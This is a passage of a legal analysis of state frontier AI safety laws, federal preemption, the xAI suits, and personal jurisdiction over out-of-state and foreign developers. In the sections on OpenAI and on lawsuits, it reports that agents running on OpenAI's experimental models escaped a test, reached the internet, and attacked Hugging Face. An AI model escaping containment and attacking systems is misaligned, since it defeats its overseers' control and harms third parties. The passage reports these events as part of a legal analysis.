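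The Justice Department set up the Task Force by internal memo on 9 January 2026. The Attorney General chairs it, and its members include the Solicitor General's office, which argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court. But Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* notes that creating it did not change any developer's obligations. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the law stays in force until the department sues and a court blocks it.

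The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March 2026 to show the Task Force where to start. It had still not done so on 29 April, according to Cooper and colleagues. Under the order, states with laws on the list can lose some federal broadband money. Once the list is published, the Federal Communications Commission has 90 days to begin considering a national disclosure standard for AI models, which would compete directly with the three frontier laws. However, an agency can displace state law only if Congress has given it power over the subject, and it is doubtful that Congress has given the commission power over AI developers.

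### xAI's suit against Colorado

On 9 April 2026, xAI sued Colorado's Attorney General, Philip Weiser, in federal court to block the state's AI discrimination law, SB24-205. The law covers AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing or education. Developers must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and disclose how they trained and evaluated their systems.

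xAI claimed that the law violated its freedom of speech, was unconstitutionally vague, denied equal protection and violated the dormant Commerce Clause. Barnes & Thornburg describe two parts to the Commerce Clause claim. First, xAI argued that Colorado was regulating conduct outside the state, because the law applied to any system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer had built it. Second, it argued that the law failed Pike balancing, because a developer might have to retrain its model for the whole country while the benefits to Colorado were speculative.

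The first part looks weak after *Ross*, especially because Colorado's law covers only developers that do business in the state, a condition SB 53 lacks. The second part is more interesting because a rule about discriminatory outputs could require a company to change its model. The Colorado case would therefore test Frazier's argument about training costs better than a challenge to SB 53 could.

The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, and the court agreed. The department's complaint made only an equal-protection argument and did not raise the Commerce Clause. It argued that a developer that is liable for unequal statistical results will adjust its model by race or sex to avoid them, so Colorado was in effect requiring discrimination. The department also objected to an exemption for systems that companies use to increase diversity.

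Procedure partly explains this choice. The department relied on a section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that lets the United States join a private suit over the denial of equal protection because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, if the Attorney General certifies that the case is of general public importance. That section does not cover suits about interstate commerce. The equal protection argument also suited the administration's politics. Cooper and colleagues report that officials presented the case as part of their campaign against "woke ideology". The department may also have doubted the Commerce Clause claim, but it did not have to say whether it did.

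The intervention is therefore weak evidence of how the federal government would attack SB 53. The frontier laws do not regulate discrimination, so federal lawyers would need a different argument and a different way to bring it before a court. They could file their own suit or ask a judge for permission to join someone else's under the ordinary rules for intervention.

After the intervention, xAI agreed to wait until Weiser had finished writing rules under the law before asking for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would block enforcement during the case. In return, Weiser agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on that request. At the end of April, the court had not ruled on any of xAI's four claims, and the law was still due to take effect on 30 June for everyone else.

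### xAI's suit over training data

xAI had already sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about the data they used to train generative AI systems they offer to Californians. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The federal trial court refused to block the law while the case continued, and xAI's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in late April 2026.

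This case bears only indirectly on how far state laws reach. The company mainly objects to having to reveal secrets, and it could object to that even if it had trained every model in California. But AB 2013 does make developers describe work they may have done entirely in other states, and a Ninth Circuit ruling on whether California can compel such disclosures would bind any federal judge in the state who heard a challenge to SB 53.

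Even if xAI won on trade secrets, SB 53 would be easier to defend because it lets developers remove trade secrets from their published frameworks and transparency reports, as long as they describe the nature of what they removed and give a reason where they can.

### Why nobody has sued over the frontier laws

The New York and Illinois laws' effective date of 1 January 2027 does not fully explain the lack of lawsuits. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months. Under *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a company that faces a credible threat of enforcement can also challenge a law before the state enforces it. One company sued Colorado almost three months before the law it challenged was due to take effect.

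A better explanation is that the companies the laws most clearly cover have little to gain from suing. They already publish material similar to most of what the laws require, and a suit against a safety law would attract bad publicity. OpenAI would also find it awkward to challenge SB 53 in court after asking California to strengthen it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had opposed SB 53 but made this request in August, after its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

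Developers with few links to the three states have better constitutional arguments but even less reason to sue first. If the Texas company that uses its frontier model only on its own premises sued California, it would reveal the model to the Attorney General. If it does nothing, California may never notice, and the company can still raise the same arguments in its defense if the state brings a case.

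Trade associations can sue on behalf of their members. Associations brought the cases about pork, generic drugs and gun liability, so a technology association, rather than a developer, may well challenge a frontier AI law.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California does not seem to have brought a penalty case under SB 53 either. The first public accusation came in February 2026, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law with its GPT-5.3 Codex model. OpenAI denied it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026).

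California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, but he relied on older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, running on experimental models, had reached the public internet and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it was testing, missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about how securely it ran its tests. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

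The complaint's first eight paragraphs, which summarize the case, do not mention SB 53, but the state could still argue that OpenAI competed unfairly by violating it. The Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful" business practice, and California courts let plaintiffs prove one by showing a violation of almost any other statute.

Some of the allegations would suit such an argument. Bonta says OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and SB 53 penalizes a large developer that breaks its published framework. The state would have to show that those policies were part of that framework. It could also invoke SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the statements would have to concern harm on the scale the law defines.

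The older laws are more useful to the state here. SB 53 lets Attorney General Bonta seek civil penalties but doesn't expressly let him seek an injunction. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can seek an injunction and up to $2,500 per violation, which could be a large sum if a court counts each misled customer as a violation. The nuisance statute lets the state seek an order requiring OpenAI to remove the danger. Neither of these laws requires a death or injury, whereas SB 53's duty to report a loss of control does.

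The case also shows the limits of SB 53's reporting system, because the state had to use subpoenas to find out what had happened. Bonta claims that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this alleged obstruction as a central part of the suit.

OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so the case is a poor test of California's power over developers based outside the state. It could still affect work in other states, because a court can order a company under its authority to change what it does elsewhere. If OpenAI runs its experiments on servers in Texas, an order to monitor those experiments more closely would apply there too.

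### Other suits against developers

Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups brought their own case under the same unfair-competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants. The groups say these companies cannot control their models and "must be stopped".

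If private plaintiffs could sue over SB 53 violations under California's Unfair Competition Law, the Attorney General would no longer decide alone whom to pursue. The California Supreme Court held in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) that a plaintiff can base an unfair-competition claim on a statute that private parties cannot enforce directly, unless the legislature meant to prevent such claims. SB 53 reserves its civil penalties to the Attorney General, but private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law seek injunctions and the return of money instead. A developer would argue that the legislature meant to reserve all enforcement to the state. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost money or property because of the violation, which is difficult when the violation is a missing report.

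Florida's case against OpenAI is more relevant to the question of reach because the defendant is based in another state. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court on 1 June 2026. It relied on consumer-protection, negligence, fraud and nuisance law, among other grounds, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General asks in the complaint's introduction for an order stopping the company's practices "in the State of Florida". An order limited in this way would be much easier to defend against a Commerce Clause objection than an order to stop developing models in San Francisco.

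Attorneys general can also apply pressure without suing. The Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that fifteen states had jointly demanded information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. Pennsylvania has no frontier AI law, so its request had to rest on other powers.

### How Congress could end the dispute

The dormant Commerce Clause protects Congress's power over interstate commerce, and Congress can share that power with the states. In *Prudential Insurance Co. v. Benjamin* (1946), a New Jersey insurer objected to a South Carolina tax that local insurers did not have to pay. Such a tax would normally have been unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court upheld it because Congress had passed a statute in 1945 leaving the regulation and taxation of insurance to the states.

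Congress could do the same for frontier AI. It could declare that any state may require a developer to publish a safety framework if the developer offers a frontier model to the state's residents, wherever it trained the model. Developers could then no longer argue that such a law's burden on interstate commerce outweighed its benefits to the state. Congress would have to be explicit, though. In *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984), Alaska argued that federal policy had implicitly approved its timber-processing rule, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress's consent must be "unmistakably clear".

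A state law that Congress has permitted can still violate other parts of the Constitution. Alabama relied on the same insurance statute when it taxed insurers from other states more heavily than its own, but in *Metropolitan Life v. Ward* (1985) the Supreme Court held that protecting local companies from competition was not a legitimate purpose under the Equal Protection Clause. Congress's permission also would not relax the due-process limits on a state court's power over defendants from outside the state.

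It is less clear whether Congress could authorize a state to regulate conduct wholly outside its borders. If that limit comes only from the dormant Commerce Clause, Congress can remove it. But in a footnote about *Edgar* in *Ross*, the Court suggested that the limit might come from the Constitution's division of authority among the states. In that case, Congress's consent might not remove the limit, and a company with no links to California could still object.

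Displacing state laws is more straightforward. Under the Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also expressly forbid states to regulate a subject. Baker Botts cite the Airline Deregulation Act, which bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services, and the Clean Air Act, which stops states from setting their own emission standards for new cars unless the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver. California has often received one. Congress could likewise set one national rule for AI and let selected states exceed it.

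Congress would need to word such a ban carefully. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from legalizing sports betting, because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. The Airline Deregulation Act also forbids states to pass certain laws, but it is valid because its effect is to give airlines a right to operate free of those laws. A ban on state AI laws would probably survive for the same reason, particularly if it also imposed federal duties on developers.

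### The bills in the House

Earlier attempts to displace state AI laws failed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium from a budget bill. The most relevant later proposal was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. They wanted comments before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

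A draft House bill would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

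A ban in those words would cover much of the three frontier laws, but lawyers would dispute what "development" means. The duties to follow a safety framework and assess the risks of internal use apply while a company is building and testing a model. But a developer owes a transparency report because it has deployed a model, so California could argue that the ban doesn't cover this duty. The developer would answer that the report mostly covers tests it ran during development. Both arguments are plausible, and a definition in the final bill could settle the point.

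The three-year limit would affect Illinois most. If the ban began on 1 January 2027, it would last through 2029, and the audits Illinois plans to require from 2028 could not begin until 2030. California's case against OpenAI would have a better chance of continuing, because neither unfair-competition nor nuisance law targets AI development. OpenAI could still argue that an order controlling how it tests its models would have the effect Congress wanted to prevent.

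Obernolte then introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the larger draft. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that the bill would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and catastrophic-risk assessments, so that developers do not face a patchwork of state rules.

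How much of the three acts survived would depend on the federal law's exact wording about state law. If Congress only set national duties, states could probably keep rules that a developer can follow alongside them, such as New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports. If Congress made those duties exclusive, New York could not enforce its own deadline even against a company based in Manhattan.

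Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Barmann reports that a comprehensive AI bill, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, was still before Congress in mid-November. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

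## When can a state's courts hear a case against a developer based in another state?

To collect a penalty from an out-of-state developer, an attorney general has to sue, and the court needs personal jurisdiction over the company. The Due Process Clause limits that jurisdiction, and a state's own statutes can limit it further. A developer that sells subscriptions in California or New York will rarely defeat jurisdiction there. A developer that has no dealings with the state should be able to, even if SB 53's wording covers it. The hard cases concern models that never reached the state and users who reached the model through another company.

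### Where a company is at home

A court with *general jurisdiction* over a company can hear any claim against it, wherever the events took place. In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), Argentine residents sued the German carmaker in California, alleging that its Argentine subsidiary had helped the military government abduct and kill workers. Daimler's American subsidiary sold many cars in California, and those sales made up 2.4% of Daimler's worldwide sales. The Supreme Court held that they were not enough to let a California court hear the case. A company is subject to general jurisdiction where it is incorporated and where it has its main office, and only in exceptional cases anywhere else.

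A California court can therefore hear any SB 53 case against OpenAI, including one about an experiment in Texas. Few if any large developers are at home in New York or Illinois, so those states' attorneys general will nearly always need specific jurisdiction.

### Where a company does business

*Specific jurisdiction* covers only claims connected with what the company did in the state. The doctrine comes from *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945). The shoe company was based in St. Louis and had no office in Washington, but about a dozen salesmen there showed samples and sent customers' orders to St. Louis. The state wanted the company to pay overdue contributions to its unemployment fund, calculated from the salesmen's commissions. The Supreme Court let Washington's courts hear the case because the company did regular business in the state and the debt arose from that business.

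Courts now look for purposeful availment, a claim that arises from or relates to the company's activity in the state, and basic fairness.

In *World-Wide Volkswagen v. Woodson* (1980), the Supreme Court held that Oklahoma's courts had no power over a New York car dealer because the dealer had not chosen to deal with the state, a requirement called purposeful availment. A family had bought an Audi from the dealer and had an accident in Oklahoma on their way to Arizona. The dealer could have foreseen that a buyer might drive through Oklahoma, but it did no business there.

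The required link between the claim and the state is harder to define. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), 86 Californians and 592 people from other states sued a drug company in California over the blood thinner Plavix. Although the company had sold almost 187 million Plavix pills in California, the Supreme Court held that the people from other states could not sue there, because they had not bought the drug, taken it or been harmed by it in California. Selling a product in a state therefore does not give its courts power over every claim about that product. State courts still disagree about how strict the rule is. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Mead Johnson Co. LLC v. Greear* (2026) describes a petition for the Supreme Court to decide whether Illinois courts exceeded their power in a case whose plaintiffs had no connection to Illinois.

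*Ford v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) made it easier to prove the link between a company's business in a state and a claim against the company. Ford cars had crashed in Montana and Minnesota, but Ford had originally sold those cars in other states. It argued that its business in Montana and Minnesota had not caused the claims. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 8–0. Goodwin's *US Supreme Court Rules Against Ford* (2021) says the Court found the connection "close enough". Ford had long advertised, sold and repaired the same models in both states, and a claim can *relate to* that kind of business without arising from it.

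A large company can rarely escape a state's courts by arguing that a suit there would be unfair. It has to make a compelling case that the suit would be unreasonable, and a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford to defend itself in New York.

### The states' own statutes

Section 410.10 of California's Code of Civil Procedure lets the state's courts exercise jurisdiction on any basis that the state and federal constitutions allow, so a California judge only has to decide whether jurisdiction would be constitutional. Illinois has a similar provision.

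New York's statute, section 302 of its Civil Practice Law and Rules (CPLR 302), instead lists specific acts. For the RAISE Act, the useful provision is section 302(a)(1), which covers a company that "transacts any business" in New York or contracts anywhere to supply goods or services there, if the claim arises from that business. The provisions on torts (wrongs such as negligence or fraud) would help the Attorney General much less, because failing to file a report is not obviously a tort and some courts have read one of those provisions to require the defendant's physical presence in New York.

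New York's highest court has read "arise from" broadly. In *Licci v. Lebanese Canadian Bank* (2012), victims of rocket attacks in Israel sued a bank that had no branch in New York but had repeatedly moved money through an account there, allegedly for the attackers. Although nobody in the case had been injured in New York, the court held that the claim did not have to result directly from the transfers there, as long as it was not "completely unmoored" from them.

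An attorney general's suit will often stay in state court. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned Florida's case against OpenAI to a Florida court in September 2026. State judges do not have to follow a federal appeals court's view of due process, so the most discussed recent ruling on internet companies would be persuasive but not binding in a California state court.

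### *Briskin v. Shopify*

In June 2019, Brandon Briskin, a Californian, bought athletic wear on his phone from a California retailer's website. The payment form looked like the retailer's but came from Shopify, a Canadian company that runs online shops for other businesses. Briskin alleged that Shopify placed tracking cookies on his phone without his consent, collected his personal data and used it to build a profile that it sold to merchants. He sued in federal court in California under the state's privacy laws.

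Shopify replied that it operated nationwide and did not aim at California in particular. Only about 8% of its merchants were there. A trial judge and then three appeals judges agreed that California was the wrong place to sue. They relied on earlier Ninth Circuit decisions that required a website to single out the state in some way, which lawyers called differential targeting.

A larger panel of eleven Ninth Circuit judges reversed that result in April 2025, with one dissent. Judge Wardlaw (2025), in *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc*, wrote that requiring differential targeting would let a company direct its business at all fifty states yet escape this kind of jurisdiction in every one of them. An online platform aims at a state if its contacts there are its own choice, not "random, isolated, or fortuitous", even when it seeks customers everywhere. Shopify knew that Briskin's phone was in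 California when it installed the cookies. The company warned that it could face suits in all fifty states. Wardlaw answered that this might be true but would not be unfair if Shopify did the same thing in each state. Thirty states, including California, New York and Illinois, had filed a brief supporting Briskin.

Judge Consuelo Callahan dissented, arguing that knowing a customer's location creates a relationship with the customer, not with the state. She imagined Briskin browsing as he drove from California into Nevada and on to Oregon, with Shopify's cookie exposing the company to jurisdiction in each state. Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* recounts her further objection that companies would now have to block users in a state to stay out of its courts, which might discourage online business.

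Goldman, a law professor, offers two readings of the decision. Under the narrow reading, an online seller can be sued wherever it knowingly makes a sale, if the claim relates to that sale. Under the broad reading, any website that puts a file on a Californian's device can be sued in California. He could not tell which was right. The difference hardly matters for a developer that sells subscriptions, because it usually knows its customers' billing addresses and so meets even the narrow reading, which Goldman notes many courts already followed. The broad reading matters more to a developer that only runs a public website.

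The majority also kept the older rule that a website does not give a state's courts jurisdiction merely because people there can view it. The plaintiff must show "something more". A Nevada developer that describes its unreleased model on a public web page therefore cannot be sued in California over that model just because Californians can read the page.

Within weeks of the ruling, the law firm Dechert (2025) reported that federal judges in lower courts were already recognizing how broad it appeared to be. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a pro-business group, complained that the same national retailer could now face liability in California but avoid a suit in Massachusetts, where the federal appeals court is stricter about jurisdiction.

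Briskin's case then went back to the trial court, where the judge dismissed his claims in January 2026 because he had offered no good evidence that Shopify's practices in 2019 were the same as in 2021, when he learned of them. Goldman, in *The Ninth Circuit Wrecked Internet Jurisdiction Law…And For What?*, asks whether California still has jurisdiction if Shopify never broke California law. It does, since a court's power to hear a claim does not depend on the claim being true. Briskin amended his complaint, and on 30 July the judge refused to dismiss the new version, according to Shopifreaks' *Shopify loses a second bid to dismiss a California class action* (2026).

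Vermont's case against Meta is closer to what a frontier AI suit would look like, because the plaintiff is a state. Vermont alleges that Instagram's design harms young users and that Meta misled people about it. Meta argued that Vermont's courts had no jurisdiction. The Vermont Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2025 because Meta had sought out the Vermont market for its own gain (Claims Journal, *US Supreme Court Denies Meta's Challenge to Vermont Social Media Addiction Lawsuit*, 2026). The US Supreme Court turned down Meta's appeal in May 2026 (Whitehurst, *Supreme Court lets Vermont's Meta lawsuit proceed*, 2026).

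### Suing over a missing document

Briskin sued over the loss of his data, and Vermont's suit is about harm to teenagers who live there. A suit under the RAISE Act or SB 53 may not involve a victim. For example, if a developer in Austin never publishes a transparency report, no New Yorker is hurt. No court seems to have decided yet whether a claim like this relates to the developer's sales in the state.

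Some old precedents help the state. Washington had to show only that International Shoe owed a payment because of its business there, not that it had hurt anyone. *Travelers Health Association v. Virginia* (1950) is a closer precedent. A Nebraska association with no office or agent in Virginia sold health insurance to Virginians by mail. Virginia ordered it to stop selling until it obtained the required permit. The Supreme Court upheld the order, relying on the association's long dealings with its roughly 800 Virginia members.

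A New York claim over a missing disclosure statement fits easily into that line of cases, because the violation is selling without filing, and the sales happen in New York. Section 1425 ties the other duties to New York too. For example, a developer that had not offered its model to New Yorkers would not owe the state a transparency report. The state can therefore argue that its claim arises from the sales, which is a closer connection than *Ford* requires.

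The developer would say that New York has the causation backwards, because the sales explain why the duty exists but the claim is about something the company failed to do in Texas. *Ford* involved a product that malfunctioned in the state and injured a resident. Tsolakidis (2022), in *Handle with Care*, describes the *Ford* rule as covering a state where the company's product injures a consumer. Without an injury, the developer would argue, the case involves only a company with customers in New York and a dispute about paperwork.

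Meta (2026) made a similar argument to the Supreme Court. It said Vermont's courts had relied on its "business model" of selling advertising, although none of Vermont's claims was about the advertisements. Meta added in its reply brief that specific jurisdiction becomes indistinguishable from general jurisdiction if a company's general way of making money is enough to establish it. A developer could make the same argument about its subscription revenue.

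The developer could also cite *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), in which a Georgia police officer seized cash from two travelers who lived in Nevada. The Supreme Court held that Nevada's courts had no jurisdiction over the officer because he had done nothing in Nevada, even though the travelers felt the loss there. A state that doesn't receive a required report is also affected at home, but if that were enough, a state could give its courts jurisdiction over any company just by requiring it to file a report.

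That last argument is right, but it only defeats a suit against a company with no other link to the state. If the developer sells the model in New York and the missing document is about that model, the state has the better case. The document gives buyers and regulators information about the product they are being offered, much as a warning label does. A California case, *Snowney v. Harrah's* (2005), supports this view. A Californian claimed that a group of Nevada hotels had failed to tell guests about an energy surcharge. The California Supreme Court let him sue in California because the hotels had advertised for customers there and his claim was about what they had left out. But he had also paid the surcharge, and a developer would stress that difference.

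This reasoning is harder to apply to SB 53. The law has no territorial clause, so a developer could argue that its California sales have nothing to do with the violation. But if a court applied the presumption against extraterritoriality and treated sales to Californians as the required link to the state, the duty would depend partly on those sales, which would strengthen the argument for jurisdiction. The Attorney General may therefore do better in court with a narrow reading of SB 53 than with a broad one.

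The state would also have to choose the right test. For torts, the Ninth Circuit usually asks whether the defendant knew its conduct would cause harm in the state. That test is a poor fit for a failure to file a report. But Wardlaw notes in *Briskin* that there is no rigid line between this test and purposeful availment, so the state could rely on the developer's sales instead and would not have to show that the missing report harmed anyone.

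Limits on jurisdiction can also block a suit that SB 53's wording would allow. Suppose a Texas drug maker trains a frontier model for its own scientists, uses it only in Texas and sells $300 million worth of pills in California each year. The company has plenty of contact with California, but none of it involves the model. Under *Bristol-Myers Squibb*, a California court should dismiss a suit over the company's missing safety framework, even if the statute covers the company. If the scientists used the model to design a drug on sale in California, the state could argue that the suit relates to those sales, but the framework would still concern the model, not the drug.

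### A Texas developer with New York subscribers

Suppose a company in Austin has annual revenue of $2 billion, including $1.92 billion from 8 million subscribers who each pay $240 a year. Its 400,000 subscribers with New York billing addresses pay $96 million a year, or 4.8% of its revenue. It has no office or staff in New York.

A New York court has no general jurisdiction over the company, because the $96 million does not make it at home there, just as Daimler's sales in California did not make Daimler at home in that state. But the company's 400,000 contracts to supply a service in New York satisfy section 302(a)(1), and it chose to make them. Whether the court can hear the case then depends on what the Attorney General accuses the company of.

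| Alleged violation | Link to the New York sales | Can a New York court hear the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the model without a disclosure statement | The sales are the violation | Almost certainly |
| Publishing no transparency report for that model | The company owes the report because it offers the model in New York | Very likely |
| Not reporting an incident with that model in the Austin laboratory | Same model, but the incident happened in Texas | Probably |
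| Not reporting an incident with an unreleased model in Austin | None | Probably not |

In the last row, the developer would win on jurisdiction and also because the RAISE Act would not cover the model. If an engineer working from an apartment in Brooklyn had helped train the model, the act might apply, and the engineer's work, rather than the subscriptions, would support jurisdiction. Under SB 53, the developer might have to rely on jurisdiction alone to defeat the same claim about an unreleased model.

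A state's courts may be able to hear a case even if the developer earns little money there. In *Chloé v. Queen Bee* (2010), the Second Circuit let a fashion house sue a California seller in New York over counterfeit handbags. The seller had shipped one of the bags to the Bronx and made about fifty other sales to New Yorkers. Under that decision, even 40 New York subscribers paying the company $9,600 in total would probably be enough, because the company accepted each subscriber knowing they were in New York.

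Suppose the company blocks users in New York, and the same 40 people get around the block and give Texas addresses. It still receives $9,600 from people in New York, but it didn't choose to do business there, so it has a strong argument for dismissal. That argument would be much weaker if the company later noticed their location and kept charging them.

Sales through another company are harder to judge. The Colorado developer that blocks New Yorkers may still fall under the RAISE Act because of its Chicago customer's sales there, but it resembles the car dealer in *World-Wide Volkswagen*, because someone else took its product into the state. If its contract forbade sales in New York, a court would probably dismiss the case. If it earned a fee each time a New Yorker used the product and could see that in its own billing records, it would have trouble calling the connection accidental. New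 York's law may therefore cover some developers that New York's courts cannot reach. (Downloads of published weights raise a related problem, since the developer may not know who has them.)

A developer's terms of use will not stop a state from suing in its own courts. Many developers require customers to bring any lawsuit in a particular place, but a state attorney general has not agreed to those terms. Such clauses do not always bind customers either. A California federal judge found that the Grok chatbot's sign-up and chat screens did not make the terms conspicuous enough, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*.

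### Does registering or filing amount to consent?

If a company agrees to a court's jurisdiction, it doesn't matter where its customers are. Some states have tried to get that agreement in advance from every company that registers to do business there. Robert Mallory, who lived in Virginia, claimed that his work for the Norfolk Southern railroad in Ohio and Virginia had given him cancer. He sued in Pennsylvania, where a statute gives the courts general jurisdiction over any company that registers. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the statute did not violate the Due Process Clause.

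Justice Samuel Alito cast the deciding vote on narrower grounds than the other four in the majority. The Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Rejects Due Process Clause Challenge to Pennsylvania Statute* (2023) explains that he relied on the railroad's extensive operations in Pennsylvania, its frequent use of the state's courts and its "clear notice" that registering meant consent. He also thought the statute might violate the dormant Commerce Clause. Greenberg Traurig's *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern Railway Co* reports that five justices, Alito and the four dissenters, were uneasy about the statute's effect on relations among the states.

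The Court has declined two chances to settle that point. Atlantic Legal Foundation's *ALF Amicus Briefs Urge Supreme Court to Revisit State Consent-by-Registration Statutes* describes petitions that raised it from two railroads, Norfolk Southern and BNSF. BNSF (2026) objected that Minnesota claimed power over suits that had no connection to the state and were between people and companies from elsewhere. The justices declined to hear BNSF's case on 4 May 2026, according to Chiem's *Justices Rebuff BNSF Bid To Curb Post-Mallory Forum Shopping* (2026). They turned down Norfolk Southern's on 5 October, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Norfolk Southern v. Mallory* (2026).

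New York has no statute like Pennsylvania's. In *Aybar v. Aybar* (2021), New Yorkers sued Ford and the tire maker Goodyear in New York over a fatal crash in Virginia, arguing that both companies had consented by registering in New York. The Court of Appeals disagreed. Registering authorizes a state official to receive court papers for the company, but the statute does not mention consent to general jurisdiction, and the court declined to infer it. *Mallory* did not change that, because it allows states to treat registration as consent but does not require them to. Governor Hochul vetoed bills in 2021 and 2023 that would have made registration count as consent. California's courts do not treat registration as consent either. Illinois adopted a consent rule in 2025, but only for suits about toxic substances.

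The RAISE Act's disclosure statement is an even weaker basis for consent. It contains no agreement to be sued, and a developer that fills it in gets nothing like the clear notice that Alito thought important. But the Attorney General could present the statement as an admission that the developer has a model in New York. A company that doubts whether the act covers it could file under written protest, though a court might still take the filing into account.

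New York might be able to remove the doubt. The new office in the Department of Financial Services could try to require each large developer to consent, as a condition of filing, to being sued in New York under the RAISE Act. Developers would have clear notice, and their consent would cover only suits over models with a link to New York, not the unrelated out-of-state disputes that troubled Alito. It is unclear whether the office's general rulemaking power allows this, but the legislature could avoid the question by adding a sentence to the act.

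## Which foreign developers are covered, and can a state court hear a case against them?

According to published estimates, no Chinese or European developer has clearly trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so the three laws may not yet cover any of them. One large training run could change that, and Alibaba seems the most likely to attempt one. A foreign developer that crosses the threshold and sells subscriptions to Californians would find it about as hard to avoid a California court's jurisdiction as a Texas company doing the same. It would have better arguments against jurisdiction if it reached Californians only through other companies.

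### How much computing power foreign developers use

The definitions don't mention nationality, and the one enacted in SB 53 doesn't require that a model be trained in California. A model trained in Hangzhou counts if its training used enough computing power. A law firm's alert, A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, describes SB 53 more narrowly, as applying to developers that train frontier models in California, which would exclude almost every foreign laboratory.

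The best public estimates of the computing power used to train major models come from Epoch AI, a research group that marks each estimate as confident, likely or speculative. The table uses Epoch's figures for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The Kimi K3 figure is a rough calculation, explained after the table, and the Mistral figure is a common estimate for a model from 2024.

| Developer | Model | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 | Revenue in 2025 |
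|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10^25, speculative | 15% | Over $100 billion |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | About 2 × 10^25 | 20% | Apparently below $500 million |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24, likely | 10% | Not published |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-4.6 | 4.4 × 10^24, likely | 4% | Roughly $100 million |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Large 2 | About 2 × 10^25 | 20% | Apparently below $500 million |

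For comparison, Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26, five times the threshold.

Developers usually publish enough about an open model for a rough estimate of the computing power used to train it. Training takes about six operations per active parameter (a weight that the model uses on a given step) per token (a fragment of text) in the training data. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, gives 49 billion active parameters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 104.2 billion for Kimi K3. Epoch AI's estimate for the DeepSeek model therefore implies about 33 trillion tokens. If Moonshot used the same amount of text, Kimi K3 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. It would have needed 160 trillion tokens, almost five times as many, to reach 10^26. Reinforcement learning also counts and could raise the total considerably, but it would have to use about four times as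 much computing power as the original training run to make Kimi K3 a frontier model.

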